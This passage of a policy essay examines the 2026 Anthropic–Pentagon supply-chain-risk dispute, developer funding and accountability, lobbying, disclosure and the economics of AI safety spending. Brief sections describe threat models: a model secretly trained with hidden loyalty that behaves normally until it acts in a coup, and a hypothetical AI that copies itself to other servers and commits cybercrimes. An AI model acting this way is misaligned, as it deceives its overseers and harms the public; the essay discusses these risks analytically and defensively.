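Some of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Lin concluded that Congress wrote the 2010 law to stop covert attacks, and the Pentagon's instructions from 2012 mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly. The 2018 law does not require the supplier to be an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk to national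 security. He noted that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once.

The judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin gave weight to Anthropic's uncontested evidence that it cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government first warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that a future update might be poisoned. Lin thought the shift was a sign that officials had chosen the penalty before looking for reasons. The only analysis behind the designation was Michael's four-page memorandum, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was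 negotiating with Anthropic at the time, supplied it instead.

The two courts disagree on free speech. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish protected speech. Once a plaintiff shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government has to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Michael complained in a memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, which is a matter of contract.

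Timing cannot show whether officials punished Anthropic for its contract terms or for defending them in public, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the refusal and the criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's view, since he demanded that Anthropic sign but did not demand that it stay quiet. The breadth of the punishment supports Lin's view. An official who only wanted a dependable supplier would have had no reason to cut off the housing regulator or to announce the penalty on social media before starting the legal process. The legal distinction matters less for a developer's independence, because officials were trying to deter refusal in either case.

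The two judgments can operate together for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it may not ban all dealings with Anthropic. The agencies that Lin's ruling covers may not carry out the President's order. Her ruling lets the Pentagon choose its own suppliers, as long as it does so lawfully.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she said Anthropic met the definition, but she almost certainly said the opposite, since she would otherwise have had little reason to dissent. At the hearing in May, she had criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*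 (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they make the September ruling less secure than most appeals court decisions.

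Congress could settle the matter more firmly. A defence bill under discussion in July would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an eyewitness account of the hearing before Lin. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a company that refused its terms.

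### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it, and some investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

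Anthropic produced these figures as the plaintiff, and it had a strong reason to estimate high because it had to show serious harm to win an emergency order. The government did not contest them with figures of its own, and industry groups independently described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

The feared losses did not appear in the accounts. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and more than half of it came in the third quarter. The government cited this growth in court as evidence that the designation had done no lasting harm to the company's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight, because her injunction had kept the harshest measures suspended since March.

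The sequence of court orders allows a rough comparison of the two measures. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was in force for 27 days, long enough to frighten customers but too short to show its effect over a year. The exclusion under the 2018 law has applied since March, and Anthropic has still grown very quickly. So a large private developer can apparently withstand losing the Pentagon and its contractors' military work. Nobody knows whether it could withstand losing every company that sells to the Pentagon. A court order was at least as important as private funding in preventing that loss.

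The exclusion has also turned out narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation under the 2010 law let contractors use Claude for other work, including for other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Before the government's lawyers said this, contractors had only Hegseth's words to guide them. Several law firms had advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, so the ban may have influenced companies well beyond what the Pentagon had the power to order.

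The dispute did not deter investors for long. By the end of April Google had put another $10 billion into Anthropic, and the November listing went ahead less than two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion. Some investors may have expected the dispute to end, or judged that an unfriendly Pentagon was a small problem for a company growing this fast. The prospectus warned them of political backlash, but companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if the share price falls, so it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought another clash was. The listing gives officials a new way to hurt the company, because a hostile post by a president can now reduce the value of its shares within minutes.

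Anthropic was also protected because the government still wanted its products. In April it announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and briefed senior officials before making it available outside the company. Ten days later Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. Lin cited news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. A developer with the same investors but a mediocre model would have had much less bargaining power.

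### Powers that do not depend on buying anything

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, is a 1950 law that lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to put them ahead of other work. In March 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors build ventilators. It is much less clear that the Act could force a company to sell a product without its usual conditions, or to retrain a model that refuses some requests. No court has decided this for AI, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

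The same Act has also supported safety rules. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that required developers to report very large training runs, and the results of their safety tests, to the government. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a little under three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither president needed to fund a developer to use this power.

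Testing before release has mostly been voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no general power to block a model. But the Commerce Department also licenses exports of advanced technology, and a developer that wants a licence may hesitate to refuse a request for testing. Such hesitation would be another example of the rule of anticipated reactions. It could make testing more thorough, or it could only make developers more obedient.

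Export controls are probably the strongest of these powers. The Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic in the summer of 2026. They can serve ordinary security purposes, so their use against a company that is suing the government is not in itself evidence of retaliation. American export law lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product, without first making a general rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion that quarter. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the controls could affect an AI developer's own researchers as well as its customers abroad.

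A developer would also find export controls harder to fight in court. Many of Anthropic's victories before Judge Lin came under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from that review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution, but it needs evidence of their motives. Trump and Hegseth provided plenty of evidence by posting their motives online, but a more discreet official would leave less.

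Some pressure might leave no evidence. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. Those companies would learn only that another bidder had won.

### What other developers accepted

In summer 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. All four developers were privately funded, so if private funding were enough to make a company refuse, the others should have refused too. At the February meeting Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He was bargaining, but the agreements that followed broadly support his claim.

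OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it still ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. To enforce these limits, it relied on existing law and Pentagon policy cited in the contract, and on running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards. After public criticism, it added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

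Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, so his judgement deserves some caution. OpenAI's approach may be stronger in one respect, because a safeguard that runs with the model can block a request, whereas Anthropic had no way to detect a breach of its contract. The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that existing law sets most of the limits, and the government can change its policies or interpret the law generously. Anthropic had objected to the surveillance terms for that reason.

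Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly said the models were not intended for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Such an agreement would meet the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic's terms.

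Google's position on military and surveillance work has changed over time, although advertising paid for its AI work throughout. In 2018 it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees objected. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but dropped that promise in February 2025. In the intervening years, the mood among its staff and managers had changed, as had the politics in Washington and the number of competitors willing to take the work.

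Private funding therefore seems to make refusal financially possible, but not necessarily likely. Anthropic refused because its leaders valued the two limits highly, and perhaps because they expected customers and staff to approve. Its founders' voting control may also have helped, since no outside investor could order them to settle. A developer that depended on Pentagon contracts might have shared those values and still signed. It is impossible to tell from one refusal how much each factor contributed. The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect, because OpenAI says it protected the same two limits by other means.

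Having several private developers also helps the government. The Pentagon's threat to drop Anthropic was believable because OpenAI, Google and xAI could replace it. Anthropic could still resist because it had many other customers. If all four developers had kept the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the best models or compel a developer to supply him. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but their employers continued to supply the Pentagon.

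## Does independence from government money make a developer more accountable?

Private money helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon and then fight the penalties in court. It could also help a developer resist a justified government order, such as one to stop selling a dangerous model. Whether financial independence improves accountability therefore depends on who is trying to hold the developer to account, and how.

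Mark Bovens, a Dutch public administration scholar, proposed a widely used definition in 2007 under which an organisation is accountable to someone when it has to explain its conduct to them, they can question and judge it, and it may face consequences. Many people can do only part of this. A newspaper can question and judge an organisation but cannot fine it, and a customer can leave without ever hearing an explanation.

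| Who judges the developer | What they can do | How public funding could change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators | Demand information, impose fines, withhold approvals | They may go easier on a developer that the state owns or promotes |
| Courts | Order the release of documents, damages or a change of conduct | Public bodies and military contractors have some protection from lawsuits |
| Shareholders | Vote, sell their shares, sue over misleading statements | The state may be one of them, or there may be none |
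| Customers | Leave | The state may be the main customer |
| Voters | Elect legislators who can change the law | The same legislators also control the developer's budget |
| The press | Publish what it finds | Open-records laws may cover a public developer |

Private funding should do most to make a developer accountable to regulators and courts, which can punish an outsider more easily than a part of the state. In 1988, the US Supreme Court ruled that people generally cannot sue a military contractor over a faulty design if the contractor followed the government's precise specifications and warned the government of known dangers. A developer that designed its own model and sold it to everyone would have trouble using that defence. Private funding does much less to make a developer accountable to voters.

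### Do governments go easy on what they own?

The best evidence on regulators comes from American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, because public and private owners run very similar facilities under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) starts from the usual economic account, in which an organisation obeys a rule when obeying costs less than breaking it, and argues that both costs are different for a public body.

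Obeying a rule is harder for a public body because its managers need political support to raise charges or borrow for new equipment, while a private firm can usually pass the cost on to its customers. A public body also has less to lose by breaking the rule. If a city's water department is fined, residents pay, and the regulator can hardly close the department down. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature who can protect them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and then Congress exempted the dam.

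For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people, 89 percent of them public. They compared public and private facilities, adjusting for factors such as size, past violations, state, year, and local poverty and unemployment.

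| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of clean-air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
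| A financial penalty after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. Only about 5 percent of the plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a typical year, so "20 percent more likely" means about one extra facility in a hundred. The evidence that public bodies break the rules more often is also stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less, since two of the three results on punishment could easily be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro still counted the drinking-water result as support for their argument because their data covered nearly every utility. That coverage removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but chance still affects which utilities a regulator punishes over a few years.

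Nobody assigns owners to hospitals at random, either. A public hospital may have older boilers or treat patients whom private hospitals turn away, and adjusting for local poverty only partly deals with this. The most convincing result is therefore the gap in monitoring violations, which is one of the largest. These violations are missed samples and late reports, which managers control whatever the state of the pipes. But the difference in clean-air violations was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter. A 2008 study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro read its results as broadly consistent with theirs. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental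 regulations* (2015).

The study is about ownership, so little of it applies to a developer that receives a grant or sells to a ministry. Even for a state-owned developer, only half of the theory fits well. A government willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI could probably pay for safety tests. But it might well hesitate to punish its own laboratory, particularly if its army or cyber defences relied on the laboratory's models. A government could rely just as heavily on a private developer, and then private ownership would do little to make the government stricter. Owning shares would give it one more reason to be lenient, because a large fine would lower the value of its investment.

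### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

Even a regulator that owns no part of an industry can be too lenient toward it if its job is also to make the industry grow. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made nuclear weapons, both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from it. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker 2000), the AEC offered to do research for power companies in its national laboratories and to waive the usual charges for nuclear fuel for seven years, and it also decided whether their reactors were safe enough to build.

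In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers reported that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners approved the application in August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional" to the permit. One of them, Harold Vance, admitted that they would not ordinarily approve a reactor before they were satisfied that it was safe, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

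Congress found out about the advisers' doubts because the AEC needed money. At a budget hearing in June, the agency's chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to show that the industry was making progress by mentioning that he would attend the ground-breaking for the reactor, which his agency had not yet approved. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' conclusions while arguing for more research funds. The AEC then offered the advisers' report to the responsible congressional committee only on condition that it stayed confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. In 1957 Congress made such reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

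Some of the fuel in the reactor, Fermi 1, melted in October 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt. It is hard to know whether a more cautious AEC would have prevented this accident, but the agency's habits did not change much. In 1971, while utilities were pressing it for faster licences, it tried to keep worrying test results on emergency cooling systems from the public and even from the congressional committee.

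By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and its two successors, one for regulation and one for energy research, opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Walker adds that the AEC's regulatory staff had often imposed strict requirements over the industry's protests. He was the historian of the agency that inherited that staff, which may have made him kinder to them, though he does criticize their superiors.

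Private companies financed and owned the Detroit reactor, so private ownership did not protect the public from a lenient regulator. Congress's remedy was to create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to promote the industry. That remedy works for government-owned companies too, since the commission also licenses the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors.

In AI, the United States has a milder version of the AEC's problem. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new models, and has also been under orders since July 2025 to promote exports of American AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official. That would raise the agency's standing but could leave the conflict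 between testing and promotion in place.

### Could a separate developer refuse to help a coup?

Independence could matter most if the government itself is the danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the Oxford research group Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection if they obeyed whoever was in charge.

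Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person's interests but behave normally until it is time to act. Or a few people could have sole use of a model that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A developer outside the government could obstruct each of these by refusing to build a model that obeys one official without limits, training its models to refuse illegal orders, and selling the same capabilities to the legislature, the courts and the public. This would be harder for a government laboratory, because its director works for the people who might attempt the coup.

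However, one developer's refusal achieves little if a competitor accepts, as other developers did when the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". The developer also has to refuse before the model is installed. Once Claude was installed, Anthropic could not see how the military used it or switch it off, so any later refusal would have to come from the model itself.

Company leaders can abuse power too, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take this as seriously as the danger from heads of state. A chief executive may have the best model months before anyone else, and a handful of engineers could give it a hidden loyalty. A private company does not normally command an army, which is a safeguard, but it also has no inspectors general or opposition party to scrutinize it. A government project would put the strongest models and the armed forces under the same leader. Several private developers would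 keep them under separate leaders, though each developer's leaders would also need watching.

The recommended safeguards mostly do not depend on who funds the developer. They include clear rules on whom a model may serve, independent checks for hidden loyalties, good security against tampering, and access to powerful models for several institutions at once. A private developer is better placed to resist a president, and a government can more easily inspect a developer that it does not depend on. The developer and the government could restrain each other, but only if the government has the legal power and expertise to inspect the company.

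### What voters can do

The democratic objection to private funding is that frontier developers make decisions that affect everyone, but voters cannot remove the people who make them. At Anthropic, even most shareholders cannot remove those people, because the founders and a trust choose the board.

Voters can't directly dismiss the head of a public laboratory either, but they elect the legislators who vote on its budget. That vote gives legislators a regular occasion to question the responsible minister and an easy way to punish bad answers. Strauss would probably have kept quiet about the Detroit reactor if he had not been asking Congress for money.

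Public money can also carry other duties. Congress's auditors can examine how an agency spends it, and inspectors general can investigate fraud and waste. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records. These duties are weaker for private organisations that receive public money. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover the data of private researchers with federal grants, because the agency had never obtained it. Congress later opened some research data from universities and other non-profits to requests, but the Act still lets agencies withhold trade secrets and classified information. A publicly funded AI project for the military could easily release almost no records.

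Governments can impose many of the same duties on developers that take no public money. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which are their policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law applies whether investors, a parent company or customers fund the developer. Its weakness is the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

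OpenAI accepts much of the democratic objection in principle. In its proposal, it says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. It supports annual outside audits, whistleblower protection and a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model anyway. The proposed federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also wants enforceable penalties for companies that fail in their transparency, reporting or safety duties, and it opposes blanket exemptions from liability for severe harms. Together, these measures cover all three parts of Bovens's definition. But the penalties and liability would follow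 a violation or a harm, so a government would still need another law to stop a dangerous release beforehand.

There are reasonable grounds for this position. An agency with a veto might use it to punish a company it disliked, as Judge Lin believed the Pentagon had done with its designation. A slow agency might hold back useful products. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision for itself.

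### Buying influence over the rules

Regulation can hold a rich developer to account only if the developer does not write it. Social scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry's influence produces policy that favours private interests over the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for signs of this in American AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

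The experts most often named agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss), which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13. Ten interviews mentioned influence over academics, such as through research funding, and nine mentioned control over the information that reaches policymakers. Influence through the media and influence through the companies' prestige each came up in seven. Most of the experts feared that industry pressure would lead to weak rules or none. In the classic theory of capture, the concern is instead that established companies will demand strict rules to keep out newcomers.

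Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy. The study recorded the opinions of a small group and could not measure whether any company had changed a law. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy goes against the public interest. Wei and colleagues point out that some industry involvement is useful, because companies know things about their models that officials don't.

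Lobbying has grown a great deal since those interviews. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI almost doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic almost tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. These figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two developers spent a record $3.17 million combined in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Meta led the big technology companies in the third quarter with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's rise to bipartisan criticism of the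 industry and the prospect of more regulation.

The companies spend a tiny share of their revenue on lobbying. Anthropic spent about one dollar on federal lobbying for every $4,600 of revenue in the first half of the year. A much poorer developer could afford the same lobbyists, so lobbying totals are a poor measure of the political effect of private wealth.

Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, their executives and prominent investors, as of late September, ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The Center campaigns for tighter rules on political money, but a total this large is hard to dismiss. The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which do not reveal their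 donors.

The donors disagree about regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. One such group, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, as an early target. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour regulation. This competition may protect voters from a one-sided campaign, but it also means that AI money pays for much of the argument on both sides, and people who distrust all the developers have no comparable sum to spend.

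Taking government money would restrain some of this. Federal law bars companies with government contracts from contributing to candidates, parties or super PACs in federal elections, although their executives can give their own money and the companies can support some non-profit groups. But public bodies also have political influence, often without donating anything. The Tennessee Valley Authority won its exemption for the dam because it had allies in Congress.

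### What a developer has to publish

People need information to judge a developer, and privately funded developers can differ enormously in how much they reveal. An unlisted American company does not have to publish its accounts, major contracts, executive pay or dealings with its shareholders. Moini argues in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that this makes no sense for companies on which much of the economy relies. More than a million organisations use OpenAI's technology, yet the company has to publish less about its finances than a small listed bank.

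Growth used to force more private companies to disclose information publicly. Since 1964, a company with enough shareholders has had to publish regular reports even if it never lists on an exchange. The limit was 500 shareholders for decades, and reaching it helped push Google into its 2004 listing. In 2012 Congress raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not count as wealthy or professional investors, and stopped counting most employees who receive shares as pay. A company can now raise hundreds of billions of dollars from a few hundred large investors and stay below the limit.

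Until October 2026 the public knew only fragments about Anthropic's finances. The filings for its stock market listing then revealed its compute commitments, the conditions on its suppliers' money and its warning that AI might "imminently" bring dramatically faster progress. They did not reveal the revenue targets in its agreement with Google. OpenAI has similar deals with suppliers, but outsiders mostly know only the totals that the companies chose to announce.

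Lying in these filings is illegal, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements, so a listed company's safety claims there are more reliable than those in a blog post. They may also be vaguer, since lawyers will remove anything that could cause trouble later. Anthropic told investors that people suing it might quote its own public warnings about AI.

Securities law protects investors, so the filings focus on risks to them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, observed that the section on risks takes up about 30 percent of the 240,000-word document and covers catastrophe, lost jobs and AI agents that escape control. The section treats each as a financial risk to Anthropic. A company need not disclose a harm that falls entirely on other people and never leads to a lawsuit, a new law or a lost customer. Anthropic's filing, for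 example, mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks to everyone else. It would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but the law requires it to send this report only to shareholders. Chakravorti also complains that the company has so far described its efforts but not its results.

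Some of his examples weaken his case. He cites both a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly accused people and the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for an OpenAI contractor, and Anthropic could hardly be expected to report on either. His underlying criticism is sound, but he understates the prospectus's value. Much of what matters to investors matters to the public too, and the warning about "imminent" acceleration was published because securities law required Anthropic to tell its shareholders.

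Moini's more modest remedy would apply the existing reporting duty to any company above some level of value, revenue or capital raised, however few shareholders it had and whether or not it listed. He says this would not regulate safety, which he thinks belongs in other laws. It would also change less than he suggests. He names xAI and Meta's AI division among the companies that tell the public too little, but Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, already publish full accounts. Those accounts combine AI with advertising or rockets, so readers cannot tell what either company spends on training or testing models. Among the largest American developers, the new rule would mainly affect OpenAI, which expects to list in 2027 anyway. Getting useful figures from the others would require a rule making parent companies report on their AI laboratories separately.

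## When does profit reward spending on safety?

Disclosure lets outsiders see more of what a developer does, but it does not make safety profitable. A privately funded developer has to earn a return, so it spends most willingly on safety when the spending wins customers or avoids costs. Whether it does either depends largely on who is harmed when an AI system fails.

### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

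Developers have a commercial reason to fix problems that hurt their customers, because those customers can complain, pay less or leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems sometimes present as fact. They discourage banks and other cautious customers from using AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated hallucinations would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

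People who never bought the product cannot respond to harm by cancelling a subscription. Trout imagines, for example, an AI system that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Lawsuits, stricter laws or a worse reputation might eventually hurt the developer, but it cannot be sure of that when it decides how long to test.

The law can give customers a reason to care about harm to outsiders by making them liable for it. If a chatbot copies a novelist's work and a business publishes the copy, the novelist can sue the business. Business customers therefore care about copyright, and in 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend some of them against such claims. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI sellers have even offered unlimited promises of this kind to keep up their sales.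 No buyer bargains in this way on behalf of the future victims of a cyberattack.

For profit to reward safety, customers must also be able to recognize the danger. Anyone can look up how often a chatbot hallucinates, but a business that builds AI into all its operations can hardly foresee everything that might go wrong. Trout's review of economic research found that companies tend to take too little care when buyers cannot judge a product's safety.

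### A market in which safety pays

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses an economic model to work out how much safety customers will pay for. One developer, called the provider, sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, called downstream firms. These could be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots occasionally give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

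The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm next decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money, through fines or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data fits the firm's particular task less well. The number b measures how expensive accidents are, β measures how quickly they become rarer with more data, and a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training. If β is 1, doubling the total in brackets halves the cost of accidents.

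A safer product saves the firms money, and the provider can profit by charging them a higher fee. But the fee usually captures only part of the saving, and the provider has already paid for the safety work when the bargaining starts. If $10 million of safety work would save ten firms $1.5 million each, a provider with half the bargaining power would collect $7.5 million of the $15 million saving, so it would not do the work. The firms would gain by paying for the work together, but each bargains alone.

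Competition gives the firms a stronger incentive. A travel agency with fewer costly accidents can charge less and take customers from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained nothing from their move. Each firm therefore values a cost saving more highly than the industry does, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, the factor is 2.33, and the firms aim for a level of safety about 53 percent above the one that would maximise their joint profit.

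However, adding competitors can also make products less safe. Each firm sells less in a crowded market, so it saves less from each improvement. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety firms aim for by about 17 percent. The provider has more incentive to invest in safety as firms are added, because its safety work serves every firm that pays for access. Total safety can therefore fall as the first few competitors arrive and rise once there are many.

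Tsoy also compares what a government could do.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit the firms' finished products | Raises it if the required level is above what firms would choose anyway | Firms may stop using AI if the standard is too strict |
| Audit the provider's AI | Makes the provider spend more, but the firms may cut their own efforts by as much | The provider may leave the market if the standard is too strict |
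| Fine firms for accidents | Raises it by making accidents more expensive | Lower profits, and perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidise safety work | Raises it if the money goes to whoever would do the extra work | Uses public money |

A stricter audit standard for the provider can leave the final product exactly as safe as before if the firms already add their own safety training. Auditing the finished product avoids this problem. Subsidies can fail in a similar way. While the firms are still adding training, a subsidy to the provider mostly replaces their spending, and only a subsidy to the firms raises the total.

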